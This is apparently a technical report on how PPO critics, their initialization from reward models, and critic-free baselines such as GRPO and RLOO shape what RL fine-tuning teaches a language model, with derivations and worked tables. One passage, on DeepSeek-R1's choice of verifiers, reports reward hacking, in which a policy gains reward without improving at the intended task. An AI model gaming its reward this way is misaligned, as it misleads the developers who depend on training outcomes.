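# How critic initialization and critic-free methods change what RL fine-tuning learns

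## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning scores each token

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training stage usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers.

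OpenAI researchers developed much of the standard method for RL fine-tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in ways that human labelers preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied nearly the same method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. Developers later applied the method to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

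In all these settings, the model chooses every token separately but usually receives only one grade, after the last token. A summary involves a few dozen such choices, and a long mathematical solution can involve tens of thousands. The algorithm has to use that one grade to score every token, and the main methods differ mostly in how they do this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final grade at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and related methods have no critic and instead compare the grades of several responses to the same prompt. A critic is a learned model with its own errors, and for years the usual practice was to initialize it as a copy of the model that assigns the grades. This report examines whether the critic's errors carry over to the language model.

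### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. In each round of training, the policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, a reward model or a verifier gives each response a reward, and the algorithm updates the policy. The next round samples from the updated policy. A full run repeats this for thousands of batches or more.

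A reward model is a language model retrained to output one score for a finished response. A verifier is a program or rule that checks the response. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used verifiers for reasoning tasks. A rule compared the final mathematical answer with the reference, and a compiler ran submitted code against test cases. The company did not use learned reward models for those tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy gained reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure.

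When the reward comes from a reward model, developers normally add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before this stage. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the reward model's score, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the size of the charge. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

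### The policy gradient and its baseline

The update itself is a policy gradient. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $a_t$ for the next token. The basic method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(R - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The bracket in front of it sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether the token's probability goes up or down. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward.

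Suppose a reward model gives one response 7 and another 8, on a prompt where 7.5 is typical. Without a baseline, the update strongly raises the probability of both responses, and raises the better one's only slightly more. Over enough samples, training still comes to favor the better response, but the update from any single batch mostly reflects which responses the policy happened to sample. Subtracting a baseline of 7.5 leaves −0.5 and +0.5, so the update lowers the probability of the worse response and raises that of the better one.

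The subtraction costs nothing on average. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard argument: as long as $b$ depends on the text so far and not on the token under judgment, its expected contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

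because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one. A baseline therefore reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value.

Ideally, the bracket would equal the advantage. Let $V(s_t)$ be the average final reward when the policy continues from $s_t$, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ the average when it first writes $a_t$ and then continues. The advantage, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, is how much better this token is than the policy's average at that point. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so every method has to estimate the advantage.

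### PPO and its four models

PPO for language models needs four networks. The policy writes the responses. The reward model grades them, unless a verifier does. The frozen reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The critic, which many papers call the value model or value function, estimates $V(s_t)$ at every token. It is a separate language model, often about as large as the policy. In place of the layer that predicts words, it has a value head, a small output layer that turns the network's internal state into one number per token.

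*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the rule for updating the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current policy gives to token $a_t$, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled the response. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The ratio lets the algorithm take several gradient steps on one batch, and the clipping stops those steps from going too far. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling and a positive advantage gets no further push once it passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, the push stops below 0.08. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, say from 0.10 down to 0.05 despite a positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped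 term and the gradient pulls it back up. Clipping limits the size of a step and has no bearing on whether the advantage has the right sign. Many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, Lambert notes, and then it never comes into play.

So the direction of learning rests on $\hat{A}_t$. PPO usually computes it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the amount by which one token changes the critic's forecast:

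$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token. Leaving the KL penalty aside, it is zero everywhere except at the end, where it is the grade and no further forecast follows. The advantage adds up this change and all the later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

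The original formula also has a discount factor $\gamma$ for delayed rewards. Researchers almost always set it to 1 for language models, since the grade applies to the whole response.

For example, suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.8 before the third.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Change δ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
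|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. At λ = 0, only the last token's advantage uses the final reward directly. Each earlier token's advantage uses the critic's next prediction in place of the outcome, which is called bootstrapping. In the same successful response, PPO would make the first token more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 0. If that token did hurt the response's chances, as the critic predicted, the negative advantage is useful information that the final reward alone could not supply. If the prediction was wrong, the error can shift the average update as well as the noise for any λ below 1. A common default is λ = 0.95.

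### What a reward model predicts and what a critic predicts

A reward model learns from comparisons. Labelers see two responses to a prompt and choose one, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log-odds that a person would prefer the first response. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both fixed the zero point afterwards, by shifting the scores until human-written answers averaged 0. The loss reads the score at one position only, the special token that marks the end of the response.

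At every prefix (the prompt plus the response so far), the critic should predict the average final reward over all the ways the current policy might finish. Developers train it with a squared-error loss on the same responses that update the policy. The training target is either the reward that followed or a mixture of that reward and the critic's own later predictions. As the policy improves, it finishes the same partial response better, so the correct prediction rises. By contrast, a reward model's score for a finished response does not depend on which policy wrote it.

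The reward model and the critic are both language models with a layer that outputs a single number related to how good the response is. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the habit of copying the reward model into the critic to this resemblance. At the end token, the copy's prediction is exactly right if the reward comes from the same reward model, because it matches the score the response is about to receive. Copying also avoids starting with a random value head, which would make meaningless predictions at first while the policy was already learning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced the summarisation work with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, kept the copied initialization, arguing that it can greatly improve the first gradients and reduce the policy's drift.

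Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic and the policy separate weights because updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training. They initialized the critic from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did the same. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, even the one with 175 billion parameters, partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable, which made them less suitable for initializing critics.

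A reward model's output layer produces a number at every token, but the loss trains only the number at the end token. In one short summary that Huang and colleagues examined, the output was −4.87 at the first token and stayed far below zero for most of the text. Over the last few tokens it rose from −3.93 to −1.83, then 0.24, then 0.65 at the end token, the only output used as the reward. They found negative outputs at almost every earlier position for all the policies and reward models they examined. As a forecast of the final reward, −4.87 is poor unless most continuations from that first token produce terrible summaries, and this one scored 0.65. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the early numbers are low because a model trained to grade finished responses scores an incomplete response as a bad one. That is plausible, but nothing in the loss requires it, and another reward model could be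 wrong at those positions in a different way.

A critic copied from a preference reward model also starts on the wrong scale when the reward comes from a verifier. A verifier typically gives 0 or 1, while a preference score is in log-odds and can be several points above or below zero. Even the critic's value at the end token therefore fails to predict the reward.

An accurate critic may also be hard to train however it is initialized. *DeepSeek-R1* argues this for long reasoning, where the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial solution gives little indication of whether the final answer will be correct.

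### Baselines without a critic

The alternative is to estimate the expected reward from other samples. The simplest form of REINFORCE uses the average reward over the batch, or a running average of recent rewards, as the baseline for every prompt. This takes little compute, but it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others. The group methods correct for difficulty by sampling $K$ responses to each prompt.

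REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gives response $i$ the mean reward of the other $K-1$ responses as its baseline:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Because a response's own reward never enters its own baseline, the argument from the policy gradient above holds exactly. GRPO uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

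GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, and its usual implementation averages the loss over each response's tokens. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Both divisions change how much weight particular prompts and answers get.

Suppose the policy answers one math problem four times and a verifier returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. For the REINFORCE column, assume the running average over recent prompts is 0.3.

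| Response | Reward | REINFORCE, running average 0.3 | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

For response 1, RLOO averages the other three rewards (0, 0 and 1) to get a baseline of 1/3, so the advantage is 2/3. For response 2, the other rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the baseline is 2/3 and the advantage is −2/3. GRPO's advantages are ±0.87 instead of ±1 if the software uses the sample standard deviation, which is about 0.58 here.

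The Dr. GRPO column, which is GRPO's advantage before the division, is three quarters of the RLOO column, and this holds for any rewards. Write $b_i$ for the leave-one-out baseline. The group mean contains the response's own reward once and the others' $K-1$ times, so

$$R_i - \text{mean} = R_i - \frac{R_i + (K-1)\,b_i}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

With four responses the factor is 3/4, and with the 16 per question that DeepSeek-AI used it is 15/16. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that including a response's own reward in its baseline biases the estimate. But this bias only rescales the estimate by a constant, which a slightly larger learning rate would undo. The substantive differences between GRPO and RLOO are the divisions, the clipping and the treatment of the KL penalty.

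All the group methods give every token of a response the same advantage. If response 2 above contains nine correct steps and one slip, the correct steps get the same −0.67 or −1 as the slip, and only averaging over many responses can separate their effects. If a group's responses all succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A critic can in principle avoid both limitations. Before the first token, a perfect critic would output the value that the leave-one-out baseline equals on average, and it would then update its prediction after each token. A critic also works with a single response per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. However, PPO has to store and train another large network, and the per-token advantages are only as good as that network's predictions.

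### Putting the question in testable form

Whether the critic passes on the reward model's biases is too vague a question to test, because a critic's error can affect the policy updates in two ways. It may add noise without changing their average direction, which more samples will fix, or it may shift the average direction. Schulman and colleagues considered the second kind of error more harmful, since training can then end at a poor solution even with unlimited data. Researchers can test for it by training the same initial policy twice on the same prompts and rewards, once with a critic copied from the reward model and once with a critic pretrained on the policy's own responses, and comparing what the two resulting policies learn.

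The matching experiment for critic-free methods keeps the reward fixed and changes the baseline. It measures behaviour that is not directly rewarded: how much longer the responses become, how far the training reward departs from an independent measure of quality, and how often the model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Published comparisons of PPO and GRPO rarely isolate the effect of the critic, because the two methods usually differ in several other ways. For example, PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. DeepSeek-AI suggests that PPO's version may implicitly penalize length, because a longer response accumulates more of the penalty. If a PPO run produces shorter answers than a GRPO run, the KL penalty may therefore be the cause, rather than the critic.

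## When an inaccurate critic changes what the policy learns

A critic's error can shift the average policy update or only make it noisier. In PPO, which of these happens depends mainly on λ, the setting that controls how much the advantage relies on the final reward versus the critic's later predictions. This part of the question can be settled with algebra, without experiments.

### At λ = 1, the critic's errors average out

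At λ = 1, the advantage of token $a_t$ is $R - V(s_t)$. The critic computes $V(s_t)$ from the prefix alone, so it doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next. $V(s_t)$ is therefore a baseline, and by the earlier proof, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if $V$ is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the baseline can be any function of what the policy sampled before $a_t$.

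At λ = 1, a badly initialized critic adds noise but no bias, and the noise can be large. In the summary that Huang and colleagues examined, the reward model's output was −4.87 after the first token and the final score was 0.65. A critic that output −4.87 at that point would give the second token an advantage of 5.52. If another continuation led to a score of −0.35, its second token would get an advantage of 4.52. The update would raise the probability of both tokens, and the shared part would cancel only over many samples, leaving the difference of 1. Suppose rewards vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 and the baseline is off by 5. The average squared advantage is then 26 instead of 1, so the algorithm needs roughly 26 times as many responses to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

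### Below λ = 1, the errors enter the gradient

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write GAE as a weighted mixture, which makes the effect of bootstrapping easier to see. If $n$ tokens remain, counting $a_t$, and the only reward comes at the end, then

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{n-1} R - V(s_t)$$

The weights on the later predictions and the reward add up to one. The final term is a baseline and drops out as before. But $s_{t+1}$ and all later prefixes contain $a_t$, so the critic's predictions there can depend on which token is chosen, and the proof doesn't cover them.

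To see what they contribute, write $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, where $V^\pi$ is the correct prediction for the current policy and $e$ is the critic's error. Averaged over the ways the policy might continue after $a_t$, the correct predictions equal $Q(s_t,a_t)$, just as the final reward does. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t, a_t] = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big]$$

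The last term is the bias, which changes the average update only if it differs between the possible next tokens. A critic that is 0.3 too high at every prefix doesn't change the average update if all continuations are equally long, but it can if their lengths differ, because a uniform error of $c$ contributes $c(1-\lambda^{n-1})$. A critic that is 1 point too low everywhere therefore favors tokens that lead to an early end. At λ = 0.95, it subtracts 0.40 from the advantage of a token with 10 more tokens after it, and 0.99 if 100 more follow.

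When the critic is copied from a reward model, $e$ starts out as the reward model's output on an unfinished response minus the average reward the policy will get by finishing it. Under any algorithm, the reward model's biases about finished responses reach the policy through $R$. With bootstrapping, the policy also learns from the reward model's outputs on unfinished responses, which it wasn't trained to score.

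Suppose two possible next tokens lead to the same expected reward, but the critic's predictions are 0.4 higher after one of them for the next 20 tokens, and equal from then on. The higher prediction immediately adds 0.4 to that token's advantage. Twenty tokens later the prediction falls back by 0.4, but GAE multiplies this drop by $\lambda^{20}$, so the token's advantage ends up $0.4(1-\lambda^{20})$ higher than the other's.

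| λ | Advantage gap between the two equally good tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.000000000008 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a perfect critic and a reward of 0 or 1, a gap of 0.26 would mean that one token raised the chance of success by 26 percentage points. Here the token doesn't change that chance, and more samples only make the estimate of the false gap more precise. The later fall doesn't correct the error if it happens whichever token the policy writes at that point, because it then acts as a baseline and its effect averages out.

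Schulman and colleagues describe the same effect as reward shaping, a technique that adds a bonus when the learner moves to a more promising state and a deduction when it moves to a less promising one. Without discounting, the bonuses and deductions cancel over a whole response, so the best policy doesn't change. With λ below 1, GAE discounts the later deductions, so a token can get credit for an optimistic prediction that never comes true.

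In an experiment that fits this account, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a modified clipping rule, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. Training at λ = 0.99 became stable when they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, 0 to 1. However, λ also set the critic's training targets in those runs, so the critic itself may have been worse at 0.99, and the comparison between the two λ values does not isolate the effect of bias in the policy's advantages.

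### How far back the final reward reaches

The last column of the table gives $\lambda^{499}$, the weight of the observed reward in the first token's advantage. At the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is practically zero, and even for a token only 100 tokens from the reward it is 0.006. The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore come almost entirely from the critic. This is no problem if the critic is accurate, because its predictions then carry the information the reward would have supplied. But if the critic is a fresh copy of a reward model, the first few hundred tokens of a 500-token response get their advantages from outputs that were never meant as forecasts.

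A fixed λ also treats short and long responses differently. At 0.999, the first of 500 tokens still gets 61% of its weight from the reward, but the first of 10,000 gets only 0.005%. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a PPO-based method from ByteDance, proposed length-adaptive GAE to deal with this. They wanted the total weight on the changes in the critic's forecast, which is about $1/(1-\lambda)$, to grow in proportion to the response length $L$. Setting it equal to $\alpha L$ gives

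$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The reward then has its lowest weight at the first token, about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long response. The constant $\alpha$ makes an enormous difference:

| α | Minimum weight of the final reward | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | *VAPO* |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | Wei and colleagues |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | Qi and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | Wei and colleagues |
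| 1.5 | 0.51 | Wei and colleagues |

Length-adaptive GAE doesn't guarantee that the reward reaches the early tokens. With the α of 0.05 in *VAPO*, responses shorter than 400 tokens even get a λ below 0.95. For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, so the reward's weight falls to about a third over 500 tokens, compared with 20 tokens when λ is 0.95. But 500 tokens is still only a twentieth of the response. Without length-adaptive GAE, the model scored 45 instead of 60 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. That gain didn't come from the reward reaching the first tokens directly. Those tokens still depended on the critic, which the team had pretrained.

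### The claim that any critic will do

Yuan and colleagues conclude instead that an arbitrary value function introduces no additional bias. They use this argument to justify decoupled GAE, which uses one λ for the policy's advantages and another for the critic's training targets. They rewrite the advantage as a mixture of later value predictions and the reward, minus $V(s_t)$, and then remove $V(s_t)$ from the expected gradient.

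Removing $V(s_t)$ is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the remaining mixture still contains the critic's predictions at every later prefix. The two tokens above are a counterexample for any λ below 1. Schulman and colleagues had already stated that λ below 1 introduces bias when the value function is inaccurate, and Venkatraman and colleagues advise against such values in language-model training for this reason. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper by Yuan and colleagues, who found that responses became shorter in training at λ = 0.95 and attribute this to a critic copied from the reward model. If an arbitrary critic left the expected gradient unchanged, its errors could not have pushed the average update toward short responses.

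The bias in the policy gradient depends on the critic's errors and the policy's λ, not on how the critic learned its predictions. Decoupled GAE relies only on this narrower claim. Training the critic at λ = 1 while computing the policy's advantages at λ = 0.95 therefore adds no bias of its own, and it may reduce the bias by making the critic more accurate.

### What a bad baseline can still do at λ = 1

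The proof for λ = 1 concerns the average of an unclipped gradient over infinitely many responses. A real run makes a few hundred or a few thousand updates from finite batches, and each update changes which responses the policy samples next, so an unlucky step can have lasting effects. Larger batches reduce this noise, but Wei and colleagues point out that increasing the batch size can't correct bias from bootstrapping.

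The proof also assumes that $V(s_t)$ contains no information about what comes after the prefix. This assumption fails if the software trains the critic on a batch before computing that batch's advantages. In the extreme case, the critic memorizes every reward and all the advantages become zero. Schulman and colleagues avoided this by updating the policy with the old critic first. Extra information is harmless if it doesn't depend on the current token. For example, Venkatraman and colleagues could give their critic the reference answer, but not the grade of the response it was evaluating.

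Clipping also stops baseline errors from averaging out. The pushes from such an error normally sum to zero across all possible tokens, but PPO's clipping removes some of them. Suppose the critic's predictions are so low that every sampled token has a positive advantage. With the usual clipping range of 20%, a token with probability 0.001 gets no further push above 0.0012, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Over several gradient steps on one batch, the error should then favor tokens that were already likely. The clipping rule can matter a lot even at λ = 1. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the training reward collapsed under PPO's standard rule but stayed stable when they limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.

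Many PPO implementations also normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Large critic errors increase the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the useful differences between responses. Qi and colleagues note that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. The sign change also switches which of PPO's clipping bounds applies.

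If the policy and the critic share a network, the critic's errors can change the policy without passing through the advantage. A prediction of −4.87 for a reward of 0.65 has a squared error of about 30, and the gradient that reduces this error also changes the weights the policy uses to choose tokens. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks, which prevents this.

### Low baselines and early commitment

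The noise from a bad baseline can also systematically affect how quickly the policy settles on one kind of response. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions and receives a reward for each choice. It compared baselines that produced gradients with the same mean and variance. Such baselines exist because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the value that minimizes it give the same variance.

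In one problem, three actions paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner initially chose the worthless one about 88% of the time. With the baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance value, all 15 runs found the best action. With the baseline 0.5 below it, some runs settled permanently on the action that paid 0.7. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, and each repetition strengthens that tendency. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the learner becomes more likely to try something else, which they call non-committal behavior.

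They also proved that, in this three-action problem, the baseline with the lowest variance has a positive probability of leading to a suboptimal policy, while a baseline with higher variance leads to the best policy with certainty. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the action with reward 0, depending on the step size.

The effect also appeared in a multi-step task, where an agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, to reach one worth 1. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. The researchers gave the learner exact values for every action, so errors in a critic's bootstrapped predictions could not have caused this.

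*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that using the policy's true average reward as the baseline is enough to reach the best action, provided the learning rate is suitably controlled. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing variance, which is unbounded in that setting with or without the baseline.

A critic whose early predictions are several points too low is a very low baseline, so these results suggest that it could make a language model's outputs less varied early in training. The policy would concentrate on whatever outputs it happened to sample, even if neither the critic nor the reward model scored them highly. But I would not apply the theorems directly to language models.

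These results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action and so takes very large steps when that action is rare. Chung and colleagues proved that with the ordinary gradient, a learner with two actions eventually finds the better one, although in practice it could stay near the worse one for a long time.

### How training corrects the critic

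The critic's initial error is temporary if its training works. When the critic is trained to predict the final reward, the prediction that minimizes squared error at each prefix is the average final reward from that prefix, whatever the critic's initial weights.

Bootstrapped targets make the correction much slower. At λ = 0.95, the target for the first of 500 tokens consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, so accurate values have to spread backward from the end of the response. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates needed to remove the bias can grow exponentially with the delay before the reward. The proof covers problems with a finite set of states, and a neural network that generalizes across prefixes may need fewer updates. Schulman and colleagues noticed no difference between the two kinds of target in their robot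 experiments, where rewards arrived at every step.

Bootstrapped targets can also hide a critic's inaccuracy. Qi and colleagues saw explained variance, the share of variation in the target that the critic predicts, quickly approach 1 while policy training remained unstable. The critic was predicting a target made largely from its own earlier outputs. Measuring explained variance against the observed rewards avoids this.

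Even when a critic is trained on the observed reward, it corrects some errors faster than others. When Yuan and colleagues pretrained a critic on responses from a fixed policy, its loss fell quickly and then much more slowly. They interpret the fast stage as the critic learning the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as it learning which tokens are better. If they are right, a short warm-up mostly removes the error shared by all continuations but leaves many of the errors that differ between them, which are the ones that bias the gradient when λ < 1.

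How quickly the critic's error shrinks also depends on the critic's learning rate and on how many updates it gets before and between policy updates. Suppose each critic update removes 5% of the remaining error. Ten warm-up updates would leave 60% of it, and 50 would leave 8%. Making two critic updates per policy update instead of one would roughly halve the total bias the policy receives before the error is gone. Real critics don't improve at a constant rate, but developers adjust these same settings. *VAPO* used 50 warm-up steps and gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate.

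In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's and updated the critic twice per batch. After about 400 steps, this critic explained clearly more of the variation in rewards than one updated once per batch. With two critic updates, the policy scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.0% with one, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. On the harder BeyondAIME, it scored 74.8% compared with 69.8%. The critic had already been extensively pretrained, so the comparison mainly tests how well it kept up with a changing policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) adapts the method for developers without such a critic. It initializes the critic as a copy of the policy with a new value head, then trains it for 10 steps before updating the policy.

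A critic that becomes accurate later doesn't reverse the updates its early errors caused. It learns to predict rewards for the current policy, with any behaviors the policy has learned in the meantime. The final reward can still correct those behaviors, but only if the policy continues to sample the better alternatives.

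## Starting the critic from the reward model in preference training

Copying the reward model into the critic began in preference training. Stiennon and colleagues did it for summaries in 2020 and Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT in 2022, and other developers soon treated it as part of the method. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, defines the critic as a copy of the reward model, trained to estimate returns. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) and *Tulu 3* (2024), which document the training of two families of open models, both describe starting the critic this way, and *Tulu 3* calls it the standard setup. Only a few teams compared it with an alternative, and they mostly measured reward or accuracy, so it is unclear whether the copy changed the policy's behavior in other ways.

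### What the copy contains

In the simplest implementation, the developer loads the reward model twice, freezes one copy to grade responses and trains the other as the critic. Some teams copy only part of the network. The InternLM2 team, for example, left out the reward model's output layer. This matters for inherited bias because the first policy updates use the reward model's own scores when the critic is a full copy, but otherwise use values that a new layer computes from the reward model's internal features.

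Huang and colleagues copied the full reward model, so the critic started with strongly negative outputs before the end token. They also used value clipping, which limited how fast the critic could correct these outputs by removing the gradient for a prediction once it had moved 0.2 within one batch. Moving a prediction from −4.87 to 0.65 would then take about 28 batches. That is a small part of a run of roughly 1,950 batches, but the policy is also learning during that time. At their λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 7% in the first token's advantage when a summary has the maximum 53 tokens.

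The early outputs are also nearly useless for ranking responses. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models from seven base models on about 70,000 preference pairs and tested whether they could pick the better of two responses given only the first half of each. The last column below is the root-mean-square difference between a model's outputs during a response and its final score.

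| Base model | Accuracy on full responses | Accuracy on first halves | Typical distance from final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the two largest models did much better than chance on the first half of a response. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss, one pulling each intermediate output toward the final score and the other pulling it toward the next output. With these terms, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9% on first halves with no loss of accuracy on full responses, so the first halves did contain usable information.

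This complicates the idea that a copied critic passes on the reward model's biases. If a reward model overrates long answers, that bias is in its score at the end token, and nothing in ordinary training makes its output rise halfway through an answer that is going to be long. The copied critic may push the policy in some direction when λ is below 1, but that direction need not match the reward model's known preferences. However, a model that judges quality with only chance accuracy could still consistently prefer certain words or formats, and Nikulkov's test would not detect that preference.

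### Why developers expected a warm start to help

Huang and colleagues argue that starting the critic as a copy of the reward model improves the first gradients and reduces the policy's drift. They took this argument from Noukhovitch and colleagues (2023) and did not test the copy against another starting point.

I find the argument weak if it rests on the critic's first predictions. In the method *Efficient RLHF* describes, the developer often shifts the reward model's scores so that the starting policy's responses average zero. A critic that outputs zero everywhere is then correct on average from the first step, and a critic with a new output layer of small random weights starts with outputs close to zero. A full copy of the reward model that outputs around −5 for most of the response starts much further off.

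The argument for starting the critic from the reward model is stronger if it rests on the network's internal features. The reward model has learned from many thousands of comparisons between good and bad responses, so its features may make a good forecast easier to learn, even if its initial forecast is very inaccurate. If so, the copied critic should start with a larger error than the alternative but become more accurate later.

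### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

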